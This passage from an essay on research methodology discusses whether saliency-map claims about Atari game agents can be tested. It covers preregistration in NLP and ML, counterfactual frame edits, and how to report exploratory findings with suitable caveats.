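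Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by whether they produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. None meets all three standards, and attention fails all of them. That is harsh on claims that start from an attention map, because whether a claim is falsifiable depends on its wording. The claim that an agent surfaces because its oxygen bar is short is testable, wherever the idea came from.

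### What preregistration can fix

As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform with a time stamp before they begin a study. They then follow the plan and report any departures from it. Some versions include peer review of the plan. In a registered report, a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its question and methods, and publishes accepted studies whatever their results. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for registered reports in research on language processing. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), registered reports have helped psychologists publish more null findings.

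For the diver test, a registered plan would show readers that the 10-point limit and the unfamiliar shape were chosen before the results were known. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such choices can matter, using the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100 per cent of the time, because few posts do. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who has seen both results can publish only the first.

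But registering a bad hypothesis, such as that an agent will misunderstand a diver, doesn't make it easier to refute. A plan also can't rule out an explanation that nobody listed. And cheating is easier here than in medicine, where a trial takes years and involves many people. Anyone with a trained agent could run the sprite test in an afternoon and register it the next day.

In principle, the date itself adds nothing to the evidence, which is a more basic objection in line with Keynes and Rubin. But readers rarely have all the runs, and a registered plan gives them some idea of what is missing.

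Trials in machine learning have shown that preregistration is workable, but not that it makes findings more reliable. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use a two-part preregistration form while building models to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. The students described the problem and the measures in the first part before training a model, and described the finished model in the second part before testing it. Beforehand, they received a copy of the data with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could explore the variables without seeing which ones predicted depression.

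Five of the six students saw clear value in the procedure. But several needed reminders to commit to a definite plan, and when asked what they would do after a disappointing test, half described steps that involved going back to the test data. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. Another student registered one way of filling in missing values and kept to it even after deciding that a different way was better, which shows a drawback of committing in advance. With so few students and no comparison group, the exercise can't show whether the form improved anyone's results.

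Their shuffling method would suit saliency maps. A researcher could shuffle which recorded action goes with which map before studying the data. She would learn how bright divers usually are on the maps and how often the agent fires, but not whether it fires when a diver is bright. She could then set sensible limits for the test before seeing whether the two are related.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has tried peer-reviewed registration. One reason, according to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, is that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same failures. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains the papers from the first workshop. For the next one, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes reviewers judging papers that had arguments and a protocol but no results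 yet. The organisers call the 2020 pilot successful, but to learn whether registered findings hold up better than ordinary ones, somebody would have to try to replicate both.

### When nobody can change the game

Atrey and colleagues note that a researcher who has the network but can't alter the game can still edit the pixels, and that they could have made all their changes to the Breakout wall this way, with more work. She could paste a shark over the diver in recorded frames and see whether the network's preference for firing changes. She would learn how it responds to those frames, but not how the game would have continued. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated changes don't work well on agents with a memory, because earlier changes can affect later responses.

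If she has only recordings of play, she can compare situations that arose naturally. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the agent's action in every state and extracted the numbers of enemies and available divers, so they could have compared how often the agent fired when there was a diver but no enemy with how often it fired when there was neither. If the two rates were the same, there would be little reason to think that divers made it shoot.

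A difference would be harder to interpret, because divers might tend to appear at depths where the agent fires a lot anyway. She would have to compare frames with the submarine in similar places, and could never be sure she had matched everything that matters. Atrey and colleagues recommend checking for a correlation first because it takes little work and can rule out a false hypothesis early. But a missing correlation isn't conclusive either, since an agent might respond to divers only at close range.

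### Reporting a finding that is still exploratory

A researcher who can't test a hypothesis in any of these ways can still publish the map as exploratory work, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts from its framework. The wording has to make clear to readers that the work is exploratory. Zahavy and colleagues did this fairly well for the score in Breakout, where they wrote that an agent "might" have trouble with the second wall and proposed an experiment to check, but their caption about the diver has no such qualification.

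A researcher writing an exploratory report should also say how many frames she looked at, how she chose the ones she printed, and which mapping methods she tried. For the diver, she might write: "We looked at 200 frames with a diver on the screen. In 30 of them the diver was among the brightest objects, and in 12 of those the agent fired towards it. The agent may respond to divers as it does to enemies, or it may fire at anything in its row. We have not tested either explanation, but replacing the diver with an unfamiliar shape would help decide between them." (The counts are invented.) This is longer than the original caption, but another researcher could start testing the explanations right away.
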